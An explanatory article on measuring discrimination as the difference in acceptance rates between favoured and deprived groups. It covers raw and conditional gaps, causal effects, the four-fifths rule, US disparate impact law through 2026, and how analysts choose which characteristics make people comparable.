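# Measuring discrimination as a difference in outcome probabilities between comparable members of favoured and deprived groups

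## What is measured, and the example used throughout

Discrimination is the worse treatment of people because of the group they belong to, regardless of their individual merit. A single decision rarely reveals it. A bank that refuses a woman a loan may have a sound reason, and perhaps only the loan officer knows. With a record of many decisions, we can compare how often members of one group get the outcome they want with how often comparable members of another group do. The difference between those two probabilities is a measure of discrimination. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which people are comparable. Computer scientists in data mining, the search for patterns in large databases, developed the measure between 2008 and 2011 from older ideas in statistics, economics and law. People who audit hiring software still compute it.

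### The record of decisions

The data form a table with one row per person. One column holds the protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that decisions should not depend on. Another holds the decision, yes or no. The remaining columns hold the other recorded information about the person, such as education, income, postcode and the job applied for. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives an example with ten job applicants. The first row describes a native man with a high-school education who applied for a board job and got it. The fifth describes a non-native man with a university degree who applied for a job in healthcare and did not get it.

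The protected attribute divides these people into two groups. The favoured group is the one the analyst suspects is treated better, and the deprived group is the other. The data may not confirm this suspicion. Legislation usually determines which attribute is protected. US federal laws, for instance, name race, religion, sex, age and several other grounds. Where an attribute has more than two values, Kamiran and Calders keep one value as the deprived group and merge the rest into the favoured group. This is convenient, but if the merged group contains a second badly treated minority, its acceptance rate falls and the measured gap shrinks.

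The positive decision is the outcome people want, such as a loan, a job offer or admission. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, points out that discrimination can occur only where one outcome is better than another, so the analyst has to decide which outcome is better before computing anything. A "yes" in the data can be the worse outcome, as when a prosecutor decides to bring criminal charges. A group's acceptance rate is the share of its members who get the positive decision. In the ten-row example, four of the five men and two of the five women got the job, so the acceptance rates are 80% and 40%, a difference of 40 percentage points.

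The decisions may come from people or from a model. For a model, the analyst puts its predictions in the decision column and repeats the same subtraction. The result can differ a good deal from the difference in the original data. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) describes an example from census data in which the positive outcome is a high income. Nobody decided these incomes in a single act, but the arithmetic is the same. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, a difference of 0.19. A simple statistical classifier trained on those records produced predictions with a difference of 0.34. With sex removed from the training data, the difference was still 0.28, because other columns carried information about sex. A characteristic that stands in for the protected attribute is called a proxy, as a postcode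 can be for race.

### Raw gap, conditional gap and causal effect

"The gap" between two groups can mean any of three numbers, and many disputes about discrimination come from confusing them.

The raw gap is the favoured group's acceptance rate minus the deprived group's, without holding anything else fixed:

raw gap = P(positive decision | favoured) − P(positive decision | deprived)

The vertical bar means "given that the person belongs to". The raw gap describes the record and needs no assumptions beyond the accuracy of the file, but it doesn't show what caused the difference. *PopResume* (2026), a study of AI systems that screen résumés, makes the same point about outcome disparities in US employment law.

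The conditional gap is the same difference among people who share certain chosen characteristics, written x:

conditional gap at x = P(positive decision | favoured, x) − P(positive decision | deprived, x)

The ten job applicants show how far the difference between comparable people can be from the raw gap. Suppose x is the type of job. All four applicants for board jobs, three men and a woman, were successful. In healthcare, one of the two men and the only woman got the job. The other three women applied for jobs in education, and all three failed. Wherever both sexes applied for the same type of job, the women did at least as well as the men, although the raw gap is 40 points. Ten rows are not evidence about any real employer, but the same thing can happen in a file with a million rows. Another difficulty is that no man applied for an education job, so we cannot tell from the record how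 a man would have fared.

A record has one conditional gap for each value of x, and each choice of characteristics gives a different set of gaps. No single number can be called "the" conditional gap until someone has chosen the characteristics and justified that choice. Social scientists have long measured gaps this way, for example by comparing the loan approval rates of two racial groups after adjusting for creditworthiness. They sometimes call the method benchmark analysis.

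The causal effect of group membership is a different kind of quantity, because it concerns decisions that nobody made. It is the change in the decision on one and the same case if the decision-maker had taken the person for a member of the other group. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, work it out for prosecutors who read a police report and choose whether to press charges. Changing a person's race is hard to make sense of, so they consider perceived race instead. One can imagine an experiment that alters the mentions of race in the report, from "white" to "Black" or the reverse, and leaves every other word alone. Each case then has two potential decisions, one for each perceived race, and the effect is the average difference between them over the cases that reached the prosecutor. With the positive decision coded as 1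 and the negative as 0, it reads:

causal effect = average of [decision if perceived as favoured − decision if perceived as deprived]

Only one of the two decisions ever occurs, so the record never contains this difference for any single person. An analyst can estimate the average difference from conditional gaps, but only under assumptions. In an example from Gaebler and colleagues, the estimate fails because prosecutors rely on witness statements that the analyst never sees and that are more common in the files of white suspects. The conditional gap then mixes the effect of race with the effect of the statements. The definition deliberately covers only the prosecutor's conduct towards people already arrested, so it excludes any bias in the arrests.

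Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, separates two causal effects that a researcher could choose to measure. One holds all other traits equal, while the other lets the traits associated with race vary with it. In his reanalysis of an election experiment, Hispanic voters showed a preference for a Hispanic candidate only when the associated traits could vary.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

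The law recognises two forms of discrimination, direct and indirect, and the three quantities relate to them differently. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, direct discrimination occurs when a person is treated less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of that origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A landlord who turns away tenants because they belong to a racial minority discriminates directly. Žliobaitė's example of indirect discrimination is a club that accepts only a driving licence as identification, which excludes people with impaired sight. The corresponding American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact.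 According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), disparate treatment involves an intention to harm, while disparate impact requires only that a neutral policy does disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group. The US Supreme Court first applied the idea of disparate impact in 1971, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. The US Justice Department has since called it unconstitutional, as SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* reports.

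The causal effect of perceived race corresponds closely to disparate treatment, as Gaebler and colleagues note. The raw gap reflects both forms, as well as innocent differences between the groups. The meaning of the conditional gap depends on which characteristics are held fixed. In redlining, for example, banks refused loans to everyone in selected neighbourhoods, whose residents were disproportionately non-white. Neighbours of different races got the same answer, so an analyst who compares people within a neighbourhood finds a gap of zero and misses the harm, which comes from the difference in treatment between neighbourhoods.

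### Where the measure comes from

Redlining was also one of the problems that led researchers to apply data mining to discrimination. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) studied rules that a computer extracts from a database of past decisions, such as "applicants of this kind get a bad credit rating". It showed that deleting the protected attribute from the data does not guarantee fair rules, because someone with background knowledge, such as census data, can connect a harmless-looking rule to a protected group. In a fuller account, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010) aimed to search a whole file of decisions, whether made by people or by automatic systems, for situations in which a group fares badly.

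Their measure was a ratio. In their example, 25% of all people in New York City are in the bad credit class, compared with 75% of Black people there, so the rate for Black people is three times the overall rate. This ratio compares the deprived group with everyone in the city, including the deprived group itself. The measure introduced at the start of this account instead takes the difference between the deprived group's rate and the favoured group's rate.

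The subtraction came from researchers with a more practical aim, to train a model on biased records without passing the bias on. *Classifying without discriminating* (Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, 2009) did this by making small changes to the records first. Work of this kind needs a measure of discrimination to reduce towards zero. In 2010 Calders and Sicco Verwer defined a discrimination score that serves the purpose. It is the raw gap, the probability of the positive class in the favoured group minus the same probability in the deprived group.

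Kamiran and Calders later justified their preference for a difference by noting that it appears in the numerator of a standard statistical test for whether an employer hires men and women at different rates. The test only indicates whether a difference exists, while the size of the difference is a reasonable gauge of how severe the discrimination is. They conceded that a ratio or measures from information theory could also be defended, so the choice is a convention, but it has lasted. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the same quantity under the name "statistical parity difference" and reports −0.170 for sex in one of its two audited systems. The value is negative because the favoured group's rate is subtracted from the disadvantaged group's rate, the reverse of the order used here.

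Early work tried to remove the whole raw gap. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011) objected that part of it may have a legitimate explanation. In the census data, for example, women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4. If a model made average incomes equal, men would be paid less than women for the same hours, which would be reverse discrimination. The paper proposed setting aside the part of the gap that an explanatory attribute accounts for. An explanatory attribute is a characteristic that the law or an expert in the field accepts as a legitimate reason for different decisions.

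### A fictitious university

Žliobaitė and colleagues illustrate this with an invented university that has two programmes, medicine and computer science. A thousand women and a thousand men apply. Every applicant takes a test, and the university decides whether to admit each one after a final interview. Sex is the protected attribute, men are the favoured group, women are the deprived group, and admission is the positive decision. The programme is the proposed explanatory attribute.

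| Programme | Group | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Women | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| Medicine | Men | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Computer science | Women | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Computer science | Men | 800 | 360 | 45% |
| Both | Women | 1,000 | 190 | 19% |
| Both | Men | 1,000 | 410 | 41% |

The raw gap is 41% minus 19%, or 22 percentage points. The example is easier than any real case because, by stipulation, test scores do not depend on sex or programme. The men and women who apply to each programme are therefore equally capable, which an analyst with real admissions data would have to argue for.

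Some of the 22-point difference in the bottom two rows comes from where people applied, so it may not all be discrimination. Within each programme, the men's acceptance rate is only ten points above the women's. Medicine is harder to enter, with 170 places for 1,000 applicants against 430 in computer science, and four in five women apply to medicine while four in five men apply to computer science. Whether the part due to these choices counts as discrimination depends on whether the choice of programme is an acceptable reason for different outcomes. The size of that part depends on the rate at which each programme would have admitted people if it had treated the sexes alike, which the table does not show.

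## Calculating the raw gap, and how disparate impact law uses it

The invented university admitted 41% of its male applicants and 19% of its female applicants. An analyst can combine these rates into one number in several ways, and the choice affects which institutions look worst. Data mining research mostly uses the difference between the rates, while American employment law has relied more on their ratio.

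### Four measures of the same gap

Write F for the favoured group's acceptance rate and D for the deprived group's. Žliobaitė lists these four measures among others:

difference = F − D = 0.41 − 0.19 = 0.22

ratio = D ÷ F = 0.19 ÷ 0.41 = 0.46

odds ratio = F(1 − D) ÷ D(1 − F) = (0.41 × 0.81) ÷ (0.19 × 0.59) = 2.96

normalised difference = (F − D) ÷ largest possible difference = 0.22 ÷ 0.60 = 0.37

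The difference is the raw gap. If the university had admitted women at the men's rate, 220 more of the thousand women would have got in. The ratio shows that a woman's chance of admission was a little under half of a man's. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Dividing the women's rate by the overall acceptance rate of 30%, as the early work on rule mining did, would give 0.63.

Odds are the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection, about 0.69 for the men and 0.23 for the women. Men were 2.2 times as likely as women to get in, but the odds ratio is larger, at 2.96, because it compares odds rather than probabilities. Researchers use the odds ratio mainly because it can be calculated directly from the coefficient in a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. A model of these admissions with sex as its only input would give men a coefficient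 of 1.09, and e raised to that power is 2.96.

The normalised difference takes account of how many places there are. The university had 600 places for 2,000 applicants. If it had favoured men as much as it could, all 600 places would have gone to men, for acceptance rates of 60% and zero. The largest possible difference is therefore 0.60, and the actual gap is 37% of it. With 1,500 places the worst case would be different: the university could admit every man and still have room for half the women, so the largest possible difference would be 0.50. The general formula covers both cases:

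largest possible difference = the smaller of (overall acceptance rate ÷ favoured group's share of applicants) and (overall rejection rate ÷ deprived group's share of applicants)

The measures can disagree sharply. The first row of this table is the invented university, and the other rows are also invented records. Each has two groups of equal size.

| Favoured group's rate | Deprived group's rate | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | Normalised difference |
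|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 19% | 0.22 | 0.46 | 2.96 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.89 | 2.25 | 0.33 |
| 15% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 3.35 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.10 | 0 | infinite | 1.00 |

The last three rows have the same difference, although the institution in the final row accepts no one from the deprived group. It accepts so few people that even total exclusion produces a gap of only ten points. Someone who compared only differences would think it fairer than the invented university.

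The ratio also has a weakness, which is that it depends on whether the analyst counts acceptances or rejections. If the favoured group is accepted 90% of the time and the deprived group 80%, the deprived group is accepted 89% as often but rejected twice as often. At 15% and 5%, it is accepted a third as often but rejected only 1.12 times as often. The second case therefore looks much worse than the first if the analyst counts acceptances, but better if the analyst counts rejections. Switching between the two outcomes doesn't change the size of the difference, which is ten points in both cases, and only inverts the odds ratio.

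The difference is suited to measuring how many people lost out, and the ratio is suited to processes in which few people succeed. If the two rates and the group sizes are published, readers can compute all four measures.

With more than two groups, an analyst can compare every pair, each group with everyone else, or each group with the most favoured one. Žliobaitė, after talking to legal experts, recommends reporting the largest gap. This prevents a merged group from hiding a second badly treated minority, although the largest of many gaps will sometimes be large by chance.

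### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

The ratio is used in the United States because of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, adopted them jointly with three other federal bodies. Under their four-fifths rule, the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. For the invented university, 80% of the men's rate is 32.8%, so it would have had to admit 328 women to meet the standard, but it admitted only 190.

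The guidelines present this as a rule of thumb, with exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count if it is significant in statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. Statistical significance concerns how easily chance could have produced a gap. Chance here means the variation one would expect if the same process handled a fresh set of applicants. For two acceptance rates, the usual test divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of that variation:

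z = (F − D) ÷ √[F(1 − F)/n<sub>F</sub> + D(1 − D)/n<sub>D</sub>]

The two n's are the numbers of applicants in the favoured and deprived groups. If a process treated both groups alike, z would fall outside −2 to 2 only about one time in twenty. The university's z is about 11, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. The US Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as grounds for suspicion in two 1977 cases, *Castaneda v. Partida* and *Hazelwood School District v. United States*.

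The two tests can conflict in a small sample. Suppose ten men and ten women apply to a firm, which hires five of the men and three of the women. The ratio is 0.60, well below four-fifths, but z is only 0.93. If the firm had chosen its eight recruits at random, it would have picked three women or fewer about a third of the time. Hiring one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.80.

A large sample can produce the opposite conflict. If a firm with 10,000 applicants of each sex hires 50% of the men and 48% of the women, the ratio is 0.96, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule, but z is 2.8. The gap is probably real but may be too small to matter much.

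Žliobaitė warns that such tests don't measure the size of a gap, and that failing to find a significant gap doesn't prove there is no discrimination, since the sample may be too small. A significant result can make chance an unlikely explanation for a raw gap, but it doesn't show whether the groups applied for different things or had different qualifications. Žliobaitė's claim that a significant result means discrimination is present therefore goes too far for a raw gap.

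### What a gap does in a disparate impact case

The legal doctrine is older than the four-fifths rule and comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971 under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Duke Power required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

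*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) gives a long account of the doctrine's history. It is an opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises federal agencies on the law. The opinion argues against the doctrine as the EEOC has applied it, but it explains the three steps of a case clearly.

1. The claimant must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
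2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The first step requires more than a gap in an employer's overall figures. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), non-white workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that they held most of the cannery jobs and few of the others. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough for the first step and required the workers to identify the specific practice responsible. Their figures showed who held the jobs, not who had applied for them, so they weren't acceptance rates. For this step, an analyst should therefore compute the gap separately at each stage of selection, where the record allows it. If the invented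 university were an employer, the claimant would look to the final interview or the division of places between the two programmes. The written test would be unlikely to be the cause, since scores do not depend on sex.

*Wards Cove* also made the second step easier for employers, who had to produce only some evidence of a business reason. The claimant then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed this part of the ruling in 1991 and put the burden of proof on the employer. Deciding whether a reason is adequate largely means deciding which characteristics may justify a difference between groups.

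A gap can therefore open a case but does not decide it. An employer with a ratio of 0.46 can win by justifying the practice, and one with a ratio of 0.85 can lose if the gap is statistically significant and the practice serves no purpose. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions.

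### When the 80% rule became a definition

Computer scientists adopted the ratio without most of this procedure. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) defined a data set as having disparate impact if the deprived group's acceptance rate is at most 80% of the favoured group's. They acknowledge that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", that business necessity can excuse a disparate impact, and that their definition ignores statistical significance.

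They wanted a definition that an outsider could test without seeing the employer's algorithm, so they proposed checking whether someone could guess each person's group from the other columns in the data. If nobody can, an algorithm that uses only those columns can't treat the groups very differently. They score a guessing method by its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates in the two groups. Random guessing scores 50%.

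The admissions table shows how this connects to the ratio. Suppose someone guesses that every successful applicant is a man and every unsuccessful one a woman. The guess is wrong for the 59% of men who failed and the 19% of women who succeeded, so the balanced error rate is 39%. This kind of guess always has an error rate of (1 − raw gap) ÷ 2. At a ratio of exactly 0.8, F is 1.25 times D, the raw gap is D/4, and the error rate becomes:

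threshold = 1/2 − D/8

For D = 0.19, the threshold is 47.6%. The university's 39% is below it, as it must be for any record that fails the 80% rule. Feldman and colleagues also proved the converse, that if a method can guess people's groups from the other columns with an error rate below the threshold, an algorithm could use those columns to make decisions that fail the rule. They also showed how to alter the columns so that they no longer reveal the group.

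The threshold is very close to 50% when few members of the deprived group succeed. At an acceptance rate of 2% it is 49.75%, so even a weak link between the data and group membership is enough for a violation. Feldman and colleagues suggest that an employer could exploit this by interviewing many people from the deprived group and hiring few of them, which would weaken the paper's guarantee. But this would also lower the group's acceptance rate, which would show in the plain ratio.

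Watkins, McKenna and Chen objected to the whole shortcut in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022). They argue that computer scientists took one part of disparate impact doctrine, called it "disparate impact" and built it into popular fairness software. Users can then believe that a ratio above 0.8 makes a system lawful or fair and that a lower one makes it unlawful, though the legal rule never had that force. Žliobaitė's survey is one example of this confusion, since it says that US courts deem decisions discriminatory when the ratio falls below 80%.

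The objection is right about the name and the threshold, but it is weaker against the ratio as a first check. The ratio takes a few minutes to calculate and needs only decisions and group membership, so an auditor can use it even when a system's owner won't disclose how the system works. Like *Griggs*, it focuses on the consequences of a practice, whatever its author intended. An auditor can accurately and usefully report that "the acceptance ratio is 0.46", but concluding from this that "the system has disparate impact" skips the question of which practice caused the gap. The auditor should also consider the system's justification before calling it unlawful.

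### US law in December 2026

Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped using the doctrine, although the statute that contains it has not changed. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which rejects disparate impact liability. According to a passage that the Justice Department quotes from the order, such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the doctrine, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

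Agencies then changed their regulations. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The department reasoned that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, and the Office of Legal Counsel repeats this argument. Title VI covers most American universities, so this change is more relevant to the admissions example than anything in Title VII. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's revised Regulation B, in effect since July 2026, no longer recognises disparate impact under the federal law on credit discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission has also renounced disparate impact cases. It argues that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination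 Cases*.

For employment, the main development was the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026. The Office found the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, unconstitutional, and proposed a narrower reading of Title VII that it considers valid. Under that reading, a disparate impact matters only as a sign that intentional discrimination is likely. News reports often say, less accurately, that the opinion declared disparate impact itself unconstitutional. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, points out that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor new legislation and binds only the EEOC, which asked for it.

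The EEOC then scheduled the withdrawal of the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the final rule was planned for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027. In October the agency sent a withdrawal to the White House for review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the document being withdrawn as decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring. Given that description and the timing, these are almost certainly the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. No final withdrawal appears to have followed by early December 2026, which would leave the rule in place for now. The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) confirms that existing requirements continue until each withdrawal takes effect.

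The withdrawal will also be limited in scope. According to the EEOC's notice, it would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines, the National Law Review reports. A separate proposal, which must go through public comment, covers the duty to keep records showing selection rates by race, sex and ethnic group. In June 2026 the White House office that reviews regulations extended its approval of this record-keeping until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). If the record-keeping proposal succeeds, some employers may stop collecting the data needed to calculate a gap.

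Courts have never had to follow the four-fifths rule. The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) explains that under Title VII the agency can make binding rules only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The three-step sequence is in the statute, so rejected applicants can still sue and state agencies can still bring cases. Under *Inclusive Communities*, plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims about housing. States such as New Jersey apply the doctrine under their own laws, and some jurisdictions require employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias.

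### The arguments over the doctrine

The central argument against disparate impact law is that it pushes employers towards the discrimination it is meant to prevent. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. To avoid the risk of a disparate impact claim, the department discarded the results because of the candidates' race. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful, because the department lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. The Office adds that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. An unofficial quota may therefore be an employer's cheapest defence against expensive lawsuits.

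Defenders can answer that the second step already protects an employer whose requirement is useful. The strength of this answer depends on how much it costs to prove that a test predicts performance. The cost may be modest for a large employer with records of its staff's work, but a small firm may find it easier to adjust how many people it selects from each group.

Employers' use of AI has strengthened the case for the doctrine in one respect. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC before the change of policy, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that automated screening can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. There may then be no intention to find, and a rule that covered only intentional discrimination would not reach the harm. Under the disparate impact provisions, the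 test is whether a screening device measures what the job requires, and an employer can investigate that whether a person or a machine does the screening.

Much now depends on how courts interpret "business necessity". The Office of Legal Counsel would accept any practice that is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and would presume that common requirements are related to the job. Its examples include aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, which are very similar to the two requirements the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. A presumption in the employer's favour is also hard to reconcile with Congress's 1991 decision to make employers prove their justification.

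The opinion has better support in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), where the Supreme Court read a ban on discriminatory results in voting law as requiring a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel expects the same logic to apply to employment. But Title VII is worded differently and sets out the employer's burden explicitly, so the extension is far from automatic. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former leaders of the EEOC have called the opinion a risk to employers. A rejected applicant could still sue an employer that relied on the opinion and stopped checking its acceptance rates, because the opinion does not bind the courts.

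## Choosing the characteristics that make people comparable

An analyst who calculates a conditional gap has to judge, much as a court does, which characteristics justify different decisions, and that choice often determines the result.

*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York City police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk a person they have stopped, meaning pat down the outer clothing, if they believe the person has a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black ones and 58% of the Hispanic ones. Being frisked is the unfavourable outcome, so Black and Hispanic pedestrians fared worse by 13 to 14 points before any adjustment. The gap shrank to 3 or 4 points when the researchers held fixed everything the officers had recorded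 before the frisk, but it was about 15 points when they held fixed only the estimated chance that the person had a weapon.

### Three questions to ask about each characteristic

The analyst should begin by listing everything the decision-maker could see, including items missing from the data, since these can also distort the result. The analyst should then ask three questions about each item.

1. Does it bear on the purpose of the decision? Žliobaitė and colleagues mention a large consultancy firm that turned down job candidates with criminal records. Having a record was correlated with race, and a court found convictions irrelevant to the screening. An analyst who compared only candidates with the same criminal record would have missed the harm.
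2. Is it a proxy for the protected attribute? A person's vocal register, for instance, reveals little about an applicant except sex.
3. Did discrimination help to produce it? A low mark from a prejudiced examiner looks the same in the file as a low mark from a fair one.

Suppose the invented university's file also contained first names and the marks that interviewers gave. The answers might be as follows.

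| Characteristic | Relevant to admission? | Proxy for sex? | Shaped by discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Yes | No, scores do not depend on sex | No, by stipulation |
| Programme | Yes, if each has its own standard | Partly, as 80% of women chose medicine | Possibly, if schools steered girls away from computing |
| Interview mark | Probably | Not obviously | Possibly, as interviewers knew each applicant's sex |
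| First name | No | Yes | Irrelevant, as it fails the other two tests |

It is safe to hold the test score fixed, but not the first name. Whether to hold the other two fixed is arguable, and the data alone are not enough to decide. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave that decision to the law or an expert because, they say, there is no objective truth about which characteristic is the more reasonable explanation. They are wary, for example, of explaining a gap by whether someone is a "husband" or a "wife", which is almost another way of recording sex.

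Postcodes cause the most disagreement. Žliobaitė and colleagues point out that a postcode may be a proxy but also carries information about house prices, which matters for a loan. In *Conscientious Classification*, a guide for data scientists, d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019) think a postcode probably has no bearing on creditworthiness except as a proxy for something else. As a compromise, the legal scholar Ian Ayres proposed including such characteristics but capping the weight of each at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues object that a suitable cap is hard to work out and defend.

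The list also depends on which kind of discrimination the analyst is investigating. To find out whether a decision-maker treated people differently because of race, the analyst compares people whose files were otherwise alike, even in respects unrelated to merit. If the question is whether a practice does unjustified harm, the comparison is between people who are equally qualified. For example, when an employer requires a diploma that is irrelevant to the job, the analyst would match people on whether they hold it in the first case but not in the second.

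### Confounders and mediators

A confounder is a characteristic that differs between the groups and affects the decision, but is not a result of group membership. Suppose a bank's white applicants are older than its Black applicants because of who lives nearby, and the bank prefers people with long careers. Age is then a confounder. It accounts for some of the raw gap in lending, and comparing applicants of the same age removes that part.

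A mediator is a characteristic through which group membership affects the decision. If segregated schools kept Black workers from finishing high school, and an employer promoted only people with diplomas, then race affected promotion through the diploma. Comparing workers with the same diploma leaves this effect out of the measured difference, although it may be what the analyst wants to measure.

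The same characteristic can be a mediator or a confounder, depending on whose conduct is being studied. Gaebler and colleagues explain this through the timing of events. A police officer's view of a suspect's race may influence what goes into the arrest report, so the report's contents are a possible mediator in a study of the officer. The report is already written when the prosecutor first forms an impression of the suspect's race, so a study of the prosecutor should adjust for its contents as confounders. It helps to write down when each characteristic was fixed and who could have influenced it.

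### The two opposite errors

Leaving out a relevant characteristic produces omitted-variable bias. If loan officers look at payment history, and payment history is correlated with race but missing from the data, a fair bank can appear to discriminate. Nobody can record everything that influences a decision, so Jung and colleagues call this problem "the rule rather than the exception" in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (2018), an earlier version of their study.

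Leaving out a relevant characteristic can overstate or understate discrimination. At the invented university, leaving out the programme raises the gap from ten points to 22, which overstates discrimination if the choice of programme is a legitimate reason. In the police data, ignoring the chance of finding a weapon understates the disparity. According to the estimate in the earlier version, 2.7% of the white pedestrians whom officers stopped had a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the Black and 1.7% of the Hispanic pedestrians. Officers therefore had slightly more reason to frisk white pedestrians, but frisked them less.

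The opposite error, which Ayres called included-variable bias, is to hold fixed a characteristic that does not justify the decision. His example was *Griggs*, the case about Duke Power's diploma requirement. The court had to decide whether the requirement itself did unjustified harm. An analyst who compared Black and white workers with the same education would find a smaller gap, or none, but would be assuming that the requirement did no such harm.

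The supplement to the recent study, *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, turns this into a small model. Half the workers are Black and half are white, and experience is a number between 0 and 1 that has the same distribution in both groups. The company promotes only people with diplomas, and their chance of promotion equals their experience:

P(promotion) = experience × diploma

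Here "diploma" is 1 for people who have one and 0 for everyone else. Suppose 70% of white workers and 30% of Black workers have diplomas. Average experience is one half, so the company promotes 35% of white workers and 15% of Black workers. Holding experience fixed leaves an average gap of 20 percentage points. Holding the diploma fixed as well reduces the gap to zero, because the company never looks at race. Zero is the right answer if the question is whether Duke Power treated Black workers differently because of their race, but it is badly wrong if the question is whether the diploma requirement harmed them without good reason.

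The invented university could produce the same illusion. Suppose its interviewers give women lower marks than equally capable men, and each programme admits everyone above a fixed mark. Men and women with the same mark in the same programme always get the same decision, so an analyst who held the interview mark fixed would find no gap, despite the ten-point difference within each programme.

Researchers often run a "kitchen sink" regression, a statistical model that adjusts for every available characteristic at once and treats the remaining gap as discrimination. This reduces the risk of leaving out something important but increases the risk of adjusting away some of the discrimination itself, so adding more characteristics is not a cautious default.

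### Adjusting only for risk

Jung and colleagues propose a three-step method, risk-adjusted regression, that uses all the columns but limits what each can explain. It suits decisions with a clear purpose and a measurable outcome. For example, officers frisk people to find weapons and record whether they found one.

1. Estimate each person's risk from all the recorded information. Risk here means the probability of the outcome that matters to the decision, in this case that the person has a weapon.
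2. Compare how often the decision-maker acts on people from different groups who have the same estimated risk, with nothing else held fixed.
3. Check how far errors in the risk estimates could change the answer, a form of sensitivity analysis.

In the second step, the researchers fit this model to the decisions:

P(frisk) = a<sub>group</sub> + b × risk

Each group has its own value of a, and b measures how strongly officers respond to risk. The adjusted gap is the value of a for Black or Hispanic pedestrians minus the value for white pedestrians. A characteristic such as a suspicious bulge can explain a difference in frisk rates, but only to the extent that it predicts weapons. In effect, the first step calculates the justifiable weights that Ayres wanted to set by hand.

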